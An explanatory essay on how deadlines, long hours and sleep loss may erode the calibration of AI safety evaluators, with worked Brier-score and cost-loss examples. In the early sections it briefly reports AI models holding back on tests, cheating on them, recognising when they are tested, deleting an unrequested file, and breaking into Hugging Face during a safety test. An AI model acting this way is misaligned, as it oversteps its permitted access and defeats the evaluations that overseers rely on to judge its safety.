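# How pressure affects researchers' confidence and their safety judgments

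## Safety judgments in AI research and the pressure they are made under

Companies that build advanced AI models test new ones for dangerous abilities before releasing them. Several of the largest have also published thresholds for how capable a model can become in areas such as hacking or biological weapons before they promise to strengthen safeguards or hold it back. Test results alone seldom show whether a model has crossed a threshold, so people have to judge, often in a small team working to a deadline.

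A hypothetical team has to say by Friday whether a new model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon. The model answers nearly every question on the standard test correctly, but so did the previous model, which the company released without known harm. A proper laboratory trial with volunteers would take six weeks. One evaluator has noticed that the model's answers get worse whenever a prompt looks like an exam question, but hasn't had time to find out why. Two of the five team members have slept badly since the last release, and a rival is launching on Monday. On Friday, the team lead reports 90% confidence that the model is below the threshold, and the company releases it.

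The team lead's statement is a safety judgment, which is a decision or probability estimate, based on incomplete evidence, about whether an AI system, experiment or release is safe enough. Its quality depends partly on the biology and partly on how often the team is right when it claims 90% confidence. If those claims turn out true nine times in ten, the executive who signs off can plan for a one-in-ten chance of error. If after a bad month they turn out true only six times in ten, the chance of error is four times what the executive believes. Sleep loss, stimulants, stress and a sense of emergency might each cause this kind of gap between confidence and accuracy, and the team might not notice.

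### What people have to judge

Most safety judgments answer one of four questions.

- **Is a capability present?** Can the model, say, break into a company's network without help? If it succeeds in a test, the matter is closed. If it fails, the testers may have asked badly or stopped too early, or the model may have held back.
- **Does an anomaly matter?** A log shows that a model deleted a file nobody had asked it to touch. That could be a fault in the test set-up or an early sign of something serious. Most anomalies turn out to be nothing, which makes it easy to wave the next one through.
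- **May a run continue?** Here the training or the experiment is already under way, and every hour of stopping costs money. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with aims its makers did not intend could do harm during training or internal tests. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, carried the remark a week after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the middle of a safety test.
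- **May the model be released?** This draws on the answers to the other questions and adds one that no test can answer, namely how much risk is worth taking. Two people can agree that the chance of serious misuse is 2% and still disagree about the release. They differ in risk attitude: how much possible loss a person accepts for a possible gain, as distinct from how likely they think the loss is.

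### Why test scores leave a gap

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score a model. Evaluators hardly need to use their own judgment when a weak model fails nearly every task in a hacking benchmark that a competent criminal would find simple. They need it more once a benchmark is saturated, meaning that new models all score near the top, because the scores can't separate a model that is good at the exercises from one that could break into a real bank. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that there is "a crisis in benchmarking" and pointed out that if everyone scores 95%, the companies may be training on the benchmark. Someone therefore has to judge whether a 95% may reflect dangerous skill or just training on the tasks.

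Harder tests are possible but expensive. A client asked Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, for a "hard mode" of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal said that to do this responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy knowledge of such flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, and bid against the Russian and North Korean governments.

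Some testers told Axios that they now get far less time with a model before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often share one connection to the model with other testers, and a cap on requests keeps them from running anything large before the deadline. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation group METR, said that models also increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when they are being tested. When a model detects a test, the evaluator has to work out from its behaviour there how it would behave outside one.

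Axios did not name or count the testers who described having days instead of weeks, so readers can't tell from the article how common such short windows are. Chan, speaking on the record, treated them as real and attributed them to companies admitting outside testers voluntarily: "you have to stay on their good side." The need to keep a company's goodwill is also a pressure, though it is unrelated to fatigue.

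An evaluator can report a model's scores accurately and still not establish whether it is safe if the benchmark is saturated, there is little time for testing, and the model may be behaving differently because it is being tested. The rest of the judgment depends on expert opinion, and Anthropic has even surveyed its own staff on whether a model had reached one of the company's thresholds.

### Calibration and the ways it fails

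An opinion used in place of a measurement should come with some indication of how accurate it is, and psychologists and forecasters have terms for describing that accuracy.

**Calibration** is the match between stated confidence and results. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain and about 20% of the days given a 20% chance. One day's weather shows very little about a forecaster's calibration, so checking it takes many forecasts. This makes calibration hard to check for safety teams, which may make only a handful of major judgments a year.

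People are **overconfident** when their average confidence is higher than the share of their judgments that turn out to be right. Someone at a pub quiz who feels 90% sure of each answer but gets 70% of them right is overconfident by 20 percentage points. A player who expects to get half the answers right, and does, knows less than the first player but is not overconfident.

**Resolution** is how well a person's confidence separates their right judgments from their wrong ones. Two students might each get 80% of the questions right on the same exam. One was unsure of a few answers, and those are mostly the wrong ones. The other felt 80% sure of every answer. Both are well calibrated, but only the first knows what to revise. Likewise, an evaluator who is 80% sure of every finding can't tell a manager which ones to recheck.

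**Calibration drift** is a change over time in how well a person's or team's stated confidence matches results. For example, a commuter promises to be home by seven "nine days out of ten", which is accurate in spring. Then roadworks start, and by autumn the promise holds only six days out of ten, but the commuter hasn't been keeping count and still makes it in good faith. Drift can also produce too little confidence. Engineers use the term for instruments, such as a kitchen scale that becomes a little less accurate each month. Medical statisticians use it for clinical prediction models whose risk estimates become less accurate as patients and treatments change. The safety judgments of a person or team can drift too, but there is no equivalent of a reference weight to check them against.

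People have one internal check, **self-monitoring**, which means judging one's own performance. Psychologists call it metacognition. A driver who notices that they are drowsy and pulls over is using it. It matters whether self-monitoring still works when the driver is very drowsy, because a person whose self-monitoring has failed will not notice the failure.

### Hours at AI companies

The best-known account of working hours is Olson and Bobrowsky's *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race* (Wall Street Journal, October 2025). It reported that top researchers and executives at Silicon Valley's biggest AI labs regularly work 80 to 100 hours a week, and that several of the researchers compared the situation to war. Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic, described trying to "speedrun 20 years of scientific progress in two years", and Madhavi Sewak of Google DeepMind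 said the work had no "natural stopping point". PYMNTS's summary of the report, *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams*, adds that many felt worn down by the pace but repeatedly said they kept such hours by choice. Axios' *Overwork is so back* (2025), which drew on the same report, suggests that the overwork is limited to a small circle of sought-after experts, some of them on seven-figure pay, so "norm" in the PYMNTS headline is too strong.

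In August 2026 the BBC published interviews with current and former workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. According to TechSpot's account of the interviews, some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic said that major development pushes can last for weeks and require more than 90 hours of work a week. A former technical employee of OpenAI recalled working at least 70 hours in most weeks before leaving in 2025, with regular "crisis meetings" and performance reviews that could end in sudden layoffs. This person now works 50 to 60 hours a week at another AI startup, outside the release periods that staff call sprints. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic responded to the BBC.

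These accounts don't come from a representative sample. The reporters spoke to people who were willing to talk, researchers with ordinary hours are less newsworthy, and the hours reported were recalled or estimated. Still, two news organisations heard similar accounts ten months apart from people at overlapping companies, and some of those people were named. It seems safe to believe that some people at leading AI companies work weeks of 80 hours or more, and that these weeks cluster around releases. Decisions about whether a release is safe are due in those same weeks. The accounts don't establish whether the people who make the safety judgments work the same hours as the people who build the product. The interviewees were mostly researchers and engineers in general, and none of those quoted described judging a model's safety at the end of a 90-hour week.

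The available surveys cover related groups rather than AI safety researchers specifically. Lenny's Newsletter (2026) surveyed tech workers in general and found that burnout had risen 11 points in a year. Spencer Greenberg's team surveyed people working on existential risk, AI, animal welfare and similar causes, and Greenberg described the results on the podcast of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. About 68% had difficulty switching off from work, and 52% said that psychological difficulties hurt their effectiveness at least moderately. This group is closer to AI safety researchers, but it mixes several fields, participants were self-selected, and only 60 to 110 people answered each question.

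University of California, Berkeley researchers followed hundreds of workers at a US technology company for eight months and found that those who used AI worked faster, took on more tasks and carried on later into the day, TechSpot reports. They also had to spend time checking the AI's output. Staff at AI companies are presumably among the heaviest users of such tools, so the finding may well apply to them. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggested, among other things, building pauses into work to evaluate decisions and reconsider assumptions.

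No survey of sleep among AI researchers seems to exist, and hours of work are a poor substitute for one. A 100-hour week leaves just under ten hours a day, so someone with a short commute and no children could still sleep seven hours a night, while someone with a newborn might work 40 hours a week and sleep four a night. In *Well-being in French Astrophysics* (2022), a survey of another group of ambitious researchers, only a third of those who worked long hours also felt short of sleep. The 2022 survey tentatively attributes the rest of the lost sleep to stress, which may keep people awake. It counted anything over the legal number of hours as long, a much lower threshold than 90, and people answered after a year of pandemic. The exact fraction therefore won't transfer to an AI lab in a sprint, but working hours are clearly not a reliable measure of tiredness. Among the BBC's interviewees,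 the plainest remark about sleep came from Amin Shali, a former Google engineer whose sleep improved after leaving. Shali had worked through nights to repair failing internal systems, not to judge the safety of AI models.

### From pressure to decision

The worry about Friday's team is that pressure changes a person's state, which affects their judgment, their self-monitoring, or both, and so changes their decision. Any of these three claims could be false even if the other two are true.

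Pressure may not change a person's state at all, as with the researcher who works 90 hours and sleeps well. It can also affect well-rested people through an urgency narrative, which is a shared account of the situation in which delay is the main danger. Researchers who compare their work to a war may believe such a narrative, and anyone who believes it could cut a check short even when they aren't tired.

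Pressure can worsen researchers' judgment without making them overconfident, as long as they notice the effect. Suppose a tired evaluator misreads a log. If they know that tiredness is affecting them, they report 60% confidence and ask a colleague to check, so the mistake does little damage. If they feel alert, they report 90% confidence and don't ask for a check. The mistake is the same, but the evaluator is overconfident only in the second case. Similarly, an evaluator who gets three days with a model instead of three weeks has less evidence, but can stay well calibrated by lowering their confidence to match.

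A bad risk estimate may not change the decision. A company willing to release at any risk below 10% will release whether its team estimates the risk at 2% or 6%, and a colleague may catch the error anyway. Pressure can also change a decision without affecting the estimate. A rested evaluator and an exhausted one might both estimate the risk at 5%, but only the exhausted one might accept it. A reviewer checking the forecast for errors would then find none, because pressure would have changed the evaluator's willingness to accept risk.

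No published study appears to have tested this chain in AI safety researchers by comparing their stated confidence with results when they were rested and when they were under pressure. Such a study would need dated probabilities from the same people over many months, a record of their sleep or hours, and outcomes to score the probabilities against. Outcomes may be the hardest to get, because nobody learns whether a withheld model would have done harm, and harm from a released model may take a year to surface or may never be traced to it.

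The existing evidence covers only single links and comes mostly from laboratory volunteers and other professions, whose situations differ from an AI evaluator's. An evaluator can often ask a colleague for a second opinion or postpone a task, which a volunteer in an overnight experiment can't do. But the volunteer's errors are easier to detect, because the experimenter can quickly check the answers against a known key.

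## Measuring calibration and the cost of getting it wrong

An evaluation team makes many small judgments before it reaches a large one. It may conclude that a model can't finish a certain hacking exercise, that a strange log entry came from a faulty test, or that a longer run would give the same result. Someone can often check such conclusions within days. If the team wrote down how sure it was beforehand, it can compare its confidence with the results. Weather forecasters and psychologists developed much the same formulas for this comparison, largely independently.

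### Bias and the Brier score

The simplest measure is bias:

*bias = average confidence − share of judgments that were right*

A positive bias means overconfidence, as with the pub-quiz player's +0.20, and a negative one means underconfidence. The measure can miss poor calibration because errors in opposite directions cancel. A team that is far too sure of half its judgments and far too unsure of the rest can have a bias of zero.

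The Brier score avoids this by scoring each judgment on its own. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950:

*Brier score = average of (p − y)²*

Here p is the stated confidence, and y is 1 if the judgment was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. A claim made at 90% adds 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong. Answering "50%" to everything gives a score of 0.25.

*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) explains that people can't improve their expected Brier score by stating a confidence they don't hold. Someone who is 70% sure and says so can expect a score of 0.21. If they say 90% to sound decisive, they can expect 0.25, which is worse.

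A bad Brier score may mean that the questions were hard, that the team was overconfident, or that its confidence had little to do with which answers were right. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to separate these. Sort the judgments into groups with the same stated confidence p. Call the share right within a group g, and the share right overall s. Then:

- *uncertainty = s × (1 − s)*
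- *resolution = average of (g − s)²*
- *reliability = average of (p − g)²*
- *Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability*

Uncertainty is the score a team would get if it gave every judgment the same confidence, equal to the overall share of its judgments that were right. It peaks at 0.25, when half the judgments are right. Resolution lowers the score, and it is large when the groups differ a lot in how often they are right. Reliability measures the gap between what people claimed and what happened, so a high value is bad, despite the name. Some psychologists call the same quantity calibration.

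### Three months of one team

A hypothetical team makes 200 judgments a month, 100 at 90% confidence and 100 at 60%. We compare a rested month with two possible versions of the crunch month that follows, when the team works very long hours before a release. The team's stated confidence is the same in all three, averaging 75%.

| | Rested month | Crunch month A | Crunch month B |
|---|---|---|---|
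| Right, of 100 judgments at 90% | 90 | 80 | 75 |
| Right, of 100 judgments at 60% | 60 | 60 | 75 |
| Share right overall | 75% | 70% | 75% |
| Bias | 0 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.1875 | 0.21 | 0.1875 |
| Resolution | 0.0225 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.005 | 0.0225 |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 0.205 | 0.21 |

In month A the team makes ten extra mistakes, all of them among the judgments it felt surest about. The team members feel as sure as they did before, but they have become overconfident because their work got worse and their confidence didn't fall with it. When an experiment finds "overconfidence" after a sleepless night, the cause may be the same. The participants may even have felt less sure than usual, if their accuracy fell further than their confidence.

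In month B, the team gets as many judgments right as it did when rested, and its average confidence still matches its average success, so a manager who checks only those two numbers will see no change. But judgments made with 90% confidence are now no more accurate than those made with 60% confidence. Suppose the manager has time to recheck 100 of the 200 judgments and picks the ones made with 60% confidence. This catches 40 of the 50 mistakes in the rested month but only 25 of 50 in month B, the number expected from picking at random.

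According to Siegert, a useful set of forecasts should have a Brier score below its own uncertainty. Month A's score was only just below, at 0.205 against an uncertainty of 0.21. Month B's was 0.21 against 0.1875, so the team would have scored better by forecasting 75% every time.

The two crunch months have nearly the same Brier score but need different fixes. Forecasters can often correct a consistent error by relabelling their probabilities, as Richardson points out for weather forecasts in *Predictability and economic value*. If the manager knew that the team's 90% had come to mean 80% in month A, they could read it that way, and the reliability term would drop to zero. Relabelling month B would turn every judgment into a 75%, which would make the team perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help the manager decide which judgments to recheck.

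A person can also have poor calibration but good resolution. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, imagine someone who gets 60% of general-knowledge questions right and gives 90% confidence to every right answer and 80% to every wrong one. The bias is +0.26, which is severe overconfidence. Yet this person's confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, and anyone who learned the pattern could use it to tell them apart. This person's resolution is far better than that of the modest-sounding team in month B.

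### Two measures from the laboratory

Psychologists who study sleep loss and stress often use other measures because their volunteers do a different task. A typical volunteer briefly sees two images, says which had the stronger pattern, rates their confidence, and repeats this several hundred times.

One measure is the **area under the type-2 ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve**. "Type 2" means that the person is judging their own answers, not the images. To draw the curve, the experimenter picks a confidence cut-off, say 80%, and works out what share of the right answers and what share of the wrong answers lie above it. Repeating this for every cut-off gives a series of points, with the share of right answers on the vertical axis and the share of wrong answers on the horizontal. The more the curve bows upwards, the better the person's confidence separates right answers from wrong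 ones.

The area under the curve is the chance that a person was more confident about a randomly chosen right answer than about a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 when confidence is unrelated to accuracy and 1 when the person was more confident about every right answer than about any wrong one. The invented team gets 0.70 in the rested month, 0.62 in month A and 0.50 in month B. Experiments have found milder versions of month B's pattern. In *Self-Knowledge Dim-Out*, Reyes, Silva and colleagues (2015) measured areas of 0.68 in people with high biological reactions to stress, 0.73 in those with medium reactions and 0.78 in those with low reactions, though the groups did not differ in accuracy or average confidence.

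A general habit of giving high or low ratings should not affect the area, but the difficulty of the task does. Someone who is purely guessing can't tell their right answers from their wrong ones, because the right ones are luck. So if a sleepless night makes people worse at spotting the pattern, the area will shrink even if they monitor their own accuracy as well as before.

The **ratio meta-d′/d′** is meant to remove that effect. The quantity d′ (pronounced "d-prime") measures how well a person does the task itself. It is the distance between the two kinds of image in the person's perception, in units of the random noise that blurs them. Someone who is guessing has a d′ of zero. Meta-d′ is the d′ that somebody with ideal self-monitoring would have needed to produce the person's confidence ratings. If a volunteer has a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1.4, the ratio is 0.7. Fleming and Lau interpret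 this as 70% efficiency, meaning that 30% of the evidence behind the answer was lost when the volunteer rated their confidence in it.

*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 of these measures on six large existing datasets. From the hardest to the easiest version of a task, the type-2 area rose by about 2.3 standard deviations, while the ratio fell by about 0.2. The ratio therefore largely corrects for task difficulty, as intended, but slightly overcorrects. Rahnev also warns against reading every ratio below 1 as lost evidence, because a person whose standard for "high confidence" varies from one answer to the next will also get a low ratio.

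The ratio is much less reliable for describing a particular person. Only one data set, with 70 participants, covered several days. In it, the test-retest reliability of a person's ratio, where 1 would be perfect agreement between days, was 0.16 with 50 answers a day and only 0.42 with 400. For average confidence it was above 0.86. A person's overall level of confidence is therefore stable, but a ratio from a single day doesn't show who has good self-monitoring. This would be a serious problem for a company that wanted to pick its evaluators by such a test, though it is less of a problem for experiments that compare the same people rested and tired.

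An AI company would struggle to use the ratio on its real work anyway. The calculation needs a two-way choice, a known answer and at least 100 answers of similar difficulty, but an evaluator's questions vary in kind and difficulty from day to day. Rahnev's data also all came from perception tasks. A team will usually have to measure only its bias, its Brier score and, if it has enough judgments, its type-2 area.

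### Confidence in each answer and confidence in the whole task

All the measures except bias need a separate confidence rating for each judgment. Many experiments only ask people at the end how they did overall, and the two kinds of confidence can differ. Sundelin, Jemstedt and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Sleep Loss on Retrospective Metacognitive Judgements*, cite evidence that whole-task ratings tend to be more overconfident than item-by-item ones and depend more on what people believe about themselves. An evaluator who takes pride in coping with little sleep may say that the week's testing went well, yet still be appropriately doubtful about a particular finding when asked about it.

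Fleming and Lau point out that a single overall rating also can't show which kind of failure has occurred. If a man rates his memory at nine out of ten and then does badly on a memory test, he may dislike giving himself low marks, or he may be unable to tell when his memory fails him. The statement "we are 90% confident that the model is below the threshold" has the same drawback, because it is a single rating that sums up dozens of findings.

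### How many judgments it takes to notice a change

Suppose that 90 of a team's 100 claims at 90% confidence were right in spring, and 80 of 100 were right in autumn. Some of that fall could be luck. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation in the difference, is

*√(0.9 × 0.1/100 + 0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.05*

The fall of 0.10 is therefore two standard errors, roughly the point at which statisticians begin to take a difference seriously. With 20 claims in each period, the standard error is 0.11, larger than the fall itself. The team would typically go from 18 right to 16, which wouldn't cause concern. If its true success rate had dropped from 90% to 80%, it would still get at least as many right in the second period about one time in four.

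Even with 100 claims per period, a real fall of this size would pass the usual significance test only about half the time. Raising that to four times in five takes about 200 claims per period. Checking whether a team is overconfident now is easier than checking whether it has drifted, because the stated 90% is a fixed number with no sampling error. If claims made at 90% confidence were right 90% of the time, a result of 80 out of 100 would be more than three standard errors below the expected 90.

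Estimates of the Brier score's parts are biased in small samples, because chance alone makes the groups look miscalibrated. Siegert discusses this bias and a partial correction for it. In the invented example, a perfectly calibrated team with 20 judgments, ten at each level, would have an expected reliability term of about 0.017, more than three times the 0.005 that real overconfidence produced in month A.

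Picking out the best forecaster on a team takes even longer. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, a guide to scoring based on a maths department's football sweepstakes, MacKay (2025) calculates how often a worse forecaster wins by luck. In one example, every question is a coin-flip, one forecaster always says 50%, and a rival is always ten points off. The rival still gets the better Brier score about 16% of the time over 100 questions, and 2% of the time over 400. MacKay won the first sweepstake by 0.002 and concluded that this was probably luck.

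These calculations treat the judgments as independent, but a safety team's judgments often aren't. If the team has misunderstood how a model responds to a certain kind of prompt, 30 findings may be wrong for the same reason, and its 100 judgments contain much less information than 100 independent ones would. The questions may also get harder. MacKay argues that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments with different sets of events. A release sprint brings a new model and unfamiliar behaviour along with the long hours, so a worse score that month doesn't prove that tiredness caused it. A team could reduce the problem by comparing similar questions across months, but it would then have fewer questions to compare.

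### From a probability to a release decision

A team's probability matters because somebody acts on it. The standard way to connect the two is the cost-loss rule, which Richardson traces back to the early twentieth century and which researchers still use for decisions such as whether to treat an icy road. Suppose that delaying a release costs C whatever happens, and that releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of L. If the probability of harm is p, releasing costs p × L on average. Releasing is the cheaper choice only when p × L is less than C, which gives:

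*release only if p is below C/L*

If waiting loses 2 units and a harmful release loses 100, releasing is the better choice only when the risk of harm is below 2%. A team that believes the risk is 1% expects to lose 1 by releasing and 2 by waiting, so it releases. If the true risk is 4%, the team has accepted an expected loss of 4 to avoid losing 2. No harm will follow 96 times out of 100, so the decision will usually look like a good one.

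Limits of a few per cent are common in other fields. Richardson lists C/L estimates of 0.03 for farmers drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. For an AI release, people can disagree enormously about L, and the limit depends on whose losses they count. A company that counts only its own losses might put L at 20 instead of 100, which would raise its limit from 2% to 10%.

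The rule assumes that waiting removes the danger completely, but a six-week delay does so only if the extra tests find the problem and the company then fixes it. If waiting would prevent just half of the expected harm, it is worth its cost of 2 only when the risk is above 4%. The rule also assumes that the decision-maker cares only about average losses and that the probabilities are calibrated. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value*, a paper on weather forecasts, describes users who compare a forecast directly with C/L as taking it "at face value".

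According to the 2015 paper, users of an unreliable forecast have to adjust the limit. If an executive knew that a team's stated risks were always a quarter of the true ones, the executive could keep the true risk below 2% by releasing only when the stated risk was below 0.5%. The executive would need a long record of the team's past estimates to know the size of the error.

A good Brier score gives little assurance that forecasts are reliable near a low risk limit. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) sets out the known result that the Brier score equals the average loss from acting on the forecasts when every limit from 0 to 100% counts equally. Limits around 2% make up a tiny part of that range. Saying 1% when the truth is 4% adds only 0.0009 to the expected Brier score, even though it would lead a company with a 2% limit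 to proceed when it should delay. Saying 60% when the truth is 50% adds 0.01, over ten times as much, although the same company would delay in either case.

The logarithmic score penalises a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, and it puts more weight on errors near 0% and 100%. It penalises the mistake at 1% slightly more than the mistake at 60% (0.026 against 0.020). Flores and colleagues also propose versions of both scores that average only over the limits a decision-maker might plausibly use. These versions seem the better choice for release decisions.

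### Four ways pressure can change the outcome

The risk limit is still 2%, and a model's true risk is 4%. A team delays the model when rested but releases it when under pressure. At least four different things could explain the change in the team's decision.

The team's **belief** may have changed, so that it now thinks the risk is 1%, perhaps because someone misread a log. This is the only one of the four that is necessarily a factual error.

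It may have a different attitude to risk. Everyone still puts the risk at 4% and agrees on the size of the losses, but now a certain loss of 2 today feels worse than a small chance of losing 100 later.

Alternatively, the team may have gathered **less evidence**, which can increase expected losses even when the team is perfectly calibrated. Suppose that 1.5% of models like this one would cause harm. Without further testing, the team correctly estimates the risk at 1.5%, which is under the limit, and releases the model at an expected loss of 1.5. Now suppose a week-long test would give a warning for one model in ten, and that 10% of the models with a warning are dangerous, compared with about 0.6% of the rest. If the team runs the test and delays release only after a warning, its expected loss is 0.7. Skipping the test therefore raises the expected loss by 0.8 per decision, minus the cost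 of running the test, and no check of the team's calibration would reveal this increase.

Finally, somebody may have **moved the threshold**. For example, the company might raise its limit from 2% to 5% after a rival announces a launch. The new limit is right if the loss from a delay really is 5 instead of 2, but an urgency narrative produces the same change without anyone having worked out that loss. A company can also keep the same limit and narrow its definition of harm, which has the same effect and is harder to spot.

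A record that contains only the word "released" fits all four explanations. Telling them apart requires the probability, the limit and the list of completed tests, each written down before the decision. The distinction matters because the fixes differ. Better calibration won't help a team that knew the risk was 4% and went ahead, and more sleep won't add a test that the schedule had no room for.

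### The cost of too little confidence

Pressure could also make a team too cautious. If it believes the risk is 4% when it is really 1%, it will delay, losing 2 to avoid an expected loss of 1. With these numbers, an unnecessary delay loses at most 2, whereas releasing a model that is certain to do harm loses 98 more than delaying it would. This is a good reason to lean towards caution when the estimate is shaky, but the losses from delay still matter, because most models may be safe, and delaying 50 harmless ones loses 100, as much as the disaster would.

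False alarms can also make people stop responding to warnings. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith apply the cost-loss rule to Aesop's shepherd boy. Six villagers running up a hill for an hour at $10 each cost $60, and three lost sheep at $200 each cost $600, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. Up to nine in ten of his warnings could be false alarms even if he followed this rule correctly, but the villagers stopped responding after two or three.

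If people respond less often to someone who warns too much, it can be better to warn only at a higher probability. In the simplest version of Roulston and Smith's model, where the response rate rises in step with the warning threshold, the best threshold for a cheap precaution is about 58%, far above what C/L alone would suggest. Britain's severe weather service used 60% for its early warnings. This result may not justify a safety team saving its objections for the models that worry it most, because the 58% comes from a model in which high and low forecast probabilities are equally common. When high probabilities are rare and the audience has little patience with false alarms, raising the threshold reduced expected costs by less than 5%. The problem is also different for a team that can stop a release itself, since the delay doesn't depend on anyone believing its warning.

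### Why nobody can check calibration on rare disasters directly

The probabilities that matter most in a release decision are the hardest to score. Suppose a company releases 20 models, its team gives each a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and no disaster happens. The chance of that record was 82% if the team's estimate was right, but still 44% if the true risk was 4% per release. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should now put about 65% on the lower one, so the record is only weak evidence for the team's estimate.

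Ruling out a 4% risk of disaster per release at the usual 95% level of confidence would take 74 releases in a row without a disaster, and ruling out 2% would take 149. A company that releases five major models a year would need about 15 years for the first and 30 for the second. The models, the safeguards and the people making the estimates would all have changed long before then. The record is also missing its most informative cases, because the company holds back the models with the highest estimated risk.

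MacKay describes a scoring rule for earthquake forecasters that deducts a small part of their pay in proportion to the probability they state, and imposes a large penalty if an earthquake follows a low estimate. The rule gives forecasters a reason to report what they really believe, but it can't show whether those beliefs were any good until there have been enough earthquakes.

A team can check its calibration on more common questions from the same work, such as whether outside testers will get past a safeguard within a week or whether a longer test will overturn a finding. A poor record on these questions is a good reason to distrust the team's estimate of a 1% chance of disaster, but a good record is weaker evidence in the estimate's favor, because predicting next week's test results correctly nine times in ten is a different skill from distinguishing a 1% chance of disaster from a 4% chance.

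## Sleep loss

Tired people make more mistakes, but it is much less clear that they fail to notice them. In many experiments, people who have been up all night rate their own work lower than rested people rate theirs, and in some studies their confidence remains as good a guide to their accuracy as it was before they lost sleep.

In an early study, Baranski, Pigeau and Angus (1994) had 16 men do sustained mental work through three days of sleep deprivation and state their confidence in their answers. The men's performance fell, but their calibration and resolution did not, so an answer given with 80% confidence was about as likely to be correct on the third day as on the first. Boardman, Porcheret and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of sleep loss on performance monitoring and error-monitoring*, reviewed 28 experiments. Two had compared confidence with accuracy in this way, and neither found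 that sleep loss changed calibration. Participants tended to be overconfident about general knowledge and well calibrated on mental arithmetic, whether or not they had slept.

Sixteen people are too few to rule out a modest change. Sundelin and colleagues tested 182 healthy adults, half of whom spent a night awake in the laboratory while the rest slept normally at home. The next day, everyone took five short tests on a phone, three times each. They reacted to a letter, added two-digit numbers, remembered the order in which squares flashed, recognised words from a list, and named the colour of a displayed word. After each test they rated their performance from 1 to 9.

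A self-rating of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular score, so the researchers checked only whether participants who scored above the median rated themselves in the upper half and those who scored below it in the lower half. Sleep-deprived participants placed themselves in the correct half 55% of the time, and rested participants 59%. The researchers had decided that a gap of more than ten percentage points would matter in practice, and they estimated the probability of a gap that large at 0.06%.

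This is less reassuring than it sounds, because guessing would give about 50% and the rested group was less than nine points above that. A ten-point gap would have required the tired group to do worse than chance. Measured from 50% instead of zero, the tired group's insight was about two-fifths lower than the rested group's, though this fraction is very uncertain. With a threshold of five points, the probability of a gap that matters rises to 21%.

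Sundelin and colleagues acknowledge this floor effect, and their results for individual tests give some reason to take it seriously. Rested people judged their own performance most accurately on the two memory tests, where about two-thirds placed themselves correctly. Those tests also had the widest estimated gaps between the groups, at roughly eight points for the flashing squares and five or six for the words. On reaction time and colour naming, neither group clearly beat guessing. The comparison of single tests was exploratory, but it suggests that losing a night's sleep may impair self-monitoring more on tests where rested people can judge themselves with some accuracy.

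### Expecting to do badly and noticing it

Sleep-deprived participants rated themselves lower than rested participants did. About half of their ratings (51%) were at or above the overall median, compared with 68% of the rested group's. The lower ratings were justified on average, because the sleep-deprived group also performed slightly worse on most of the tests.

However, people who have been up all night may rate themselves lower only because they know what sleep loss is supposed to do, without having noticed any decline. Sundelin and colleagues cite a study of nurses who were more pessimistic about their reaction times after a night shift, even though they had hardly slowed down. The 2021 review also raises this possibility. Seven of the studies it covers found that sleep loss changed how accurately people assessed themselves, across 14 tasks. Participants underestimated themselves more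 on six tasks, overestimated themselves more on five, and became more accurate on three. If people were simply noticing their own mistakes, the results should be more consistent.

The two explanations have different consequences for a safety team. An evaluator who knows they slept badly can lower all their probabilities, but they still won't know which log they misread. The evidence on resolution is less reassuring. According to the review, two experiments found a weaker link between confidence and accuracy after a lost night, though only in some testing sessions. The review also reports two others in which people short of sleep gave more wrong answers with high confidence.

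None of the reviewed studies corrected for task difficulty, for example by using the ratio meta-d′/d′, so the weaker link between confidence and accuracy could come from poorer performance alone. Either way, confidence is a less reliable guide for a manager deciding which findings to recheck.

### Mistakes that pass unnoticed

Some researchers study self-monitoring by measuring how the brain responds to individual mistakes. A volunteer must press a key in response to some signals and hold back on others, while electrodes on the scalp record brain activity. Within about a tenth of a second of a wrong press, the recording shows a dip called the error-related negativity, whether or not the person notices the mistake. A second change, the error positivity, follows 200 to 400 milliseconds after the mistake and is larger when the person is aware of it.

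In Boardman and colleagues' review, six of the ten studies of the dip found that it was smaller after sleep loss, and five of the nine studies of the later signal found the same for that signal. When the reviewers pooled the available data, both signals were weaker after sleep loss. *Neurophysiology of Sleep-Deprivation Part 1*, a 2026 review, reaches a similar conclusion but describes the results for the later signal as more variable. In one experiment, the dip did not shrink among participants who were paid for good performance. Perhaps people can keep up their monitoring for a while if enough depends on it. If so, a team that takes its release decisions seriously might be able to do the same.

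Boardman, Cross and colleagues (2024), in *Awareness of errors is reduced by sleep loss*, measured whether people recognised their own errors as well as recording their brain signals, because a weaker signal doesn't prove that someone missed a mistake. They ran two separate studies, one with 14 people who went without sleep altogether and one with 27 who had restricted sleep. The people on restricted sleep recognised fewer of their errors, took longer to recognise them, and had a weaker later brain signal. Total deprivation changed none of the measures.

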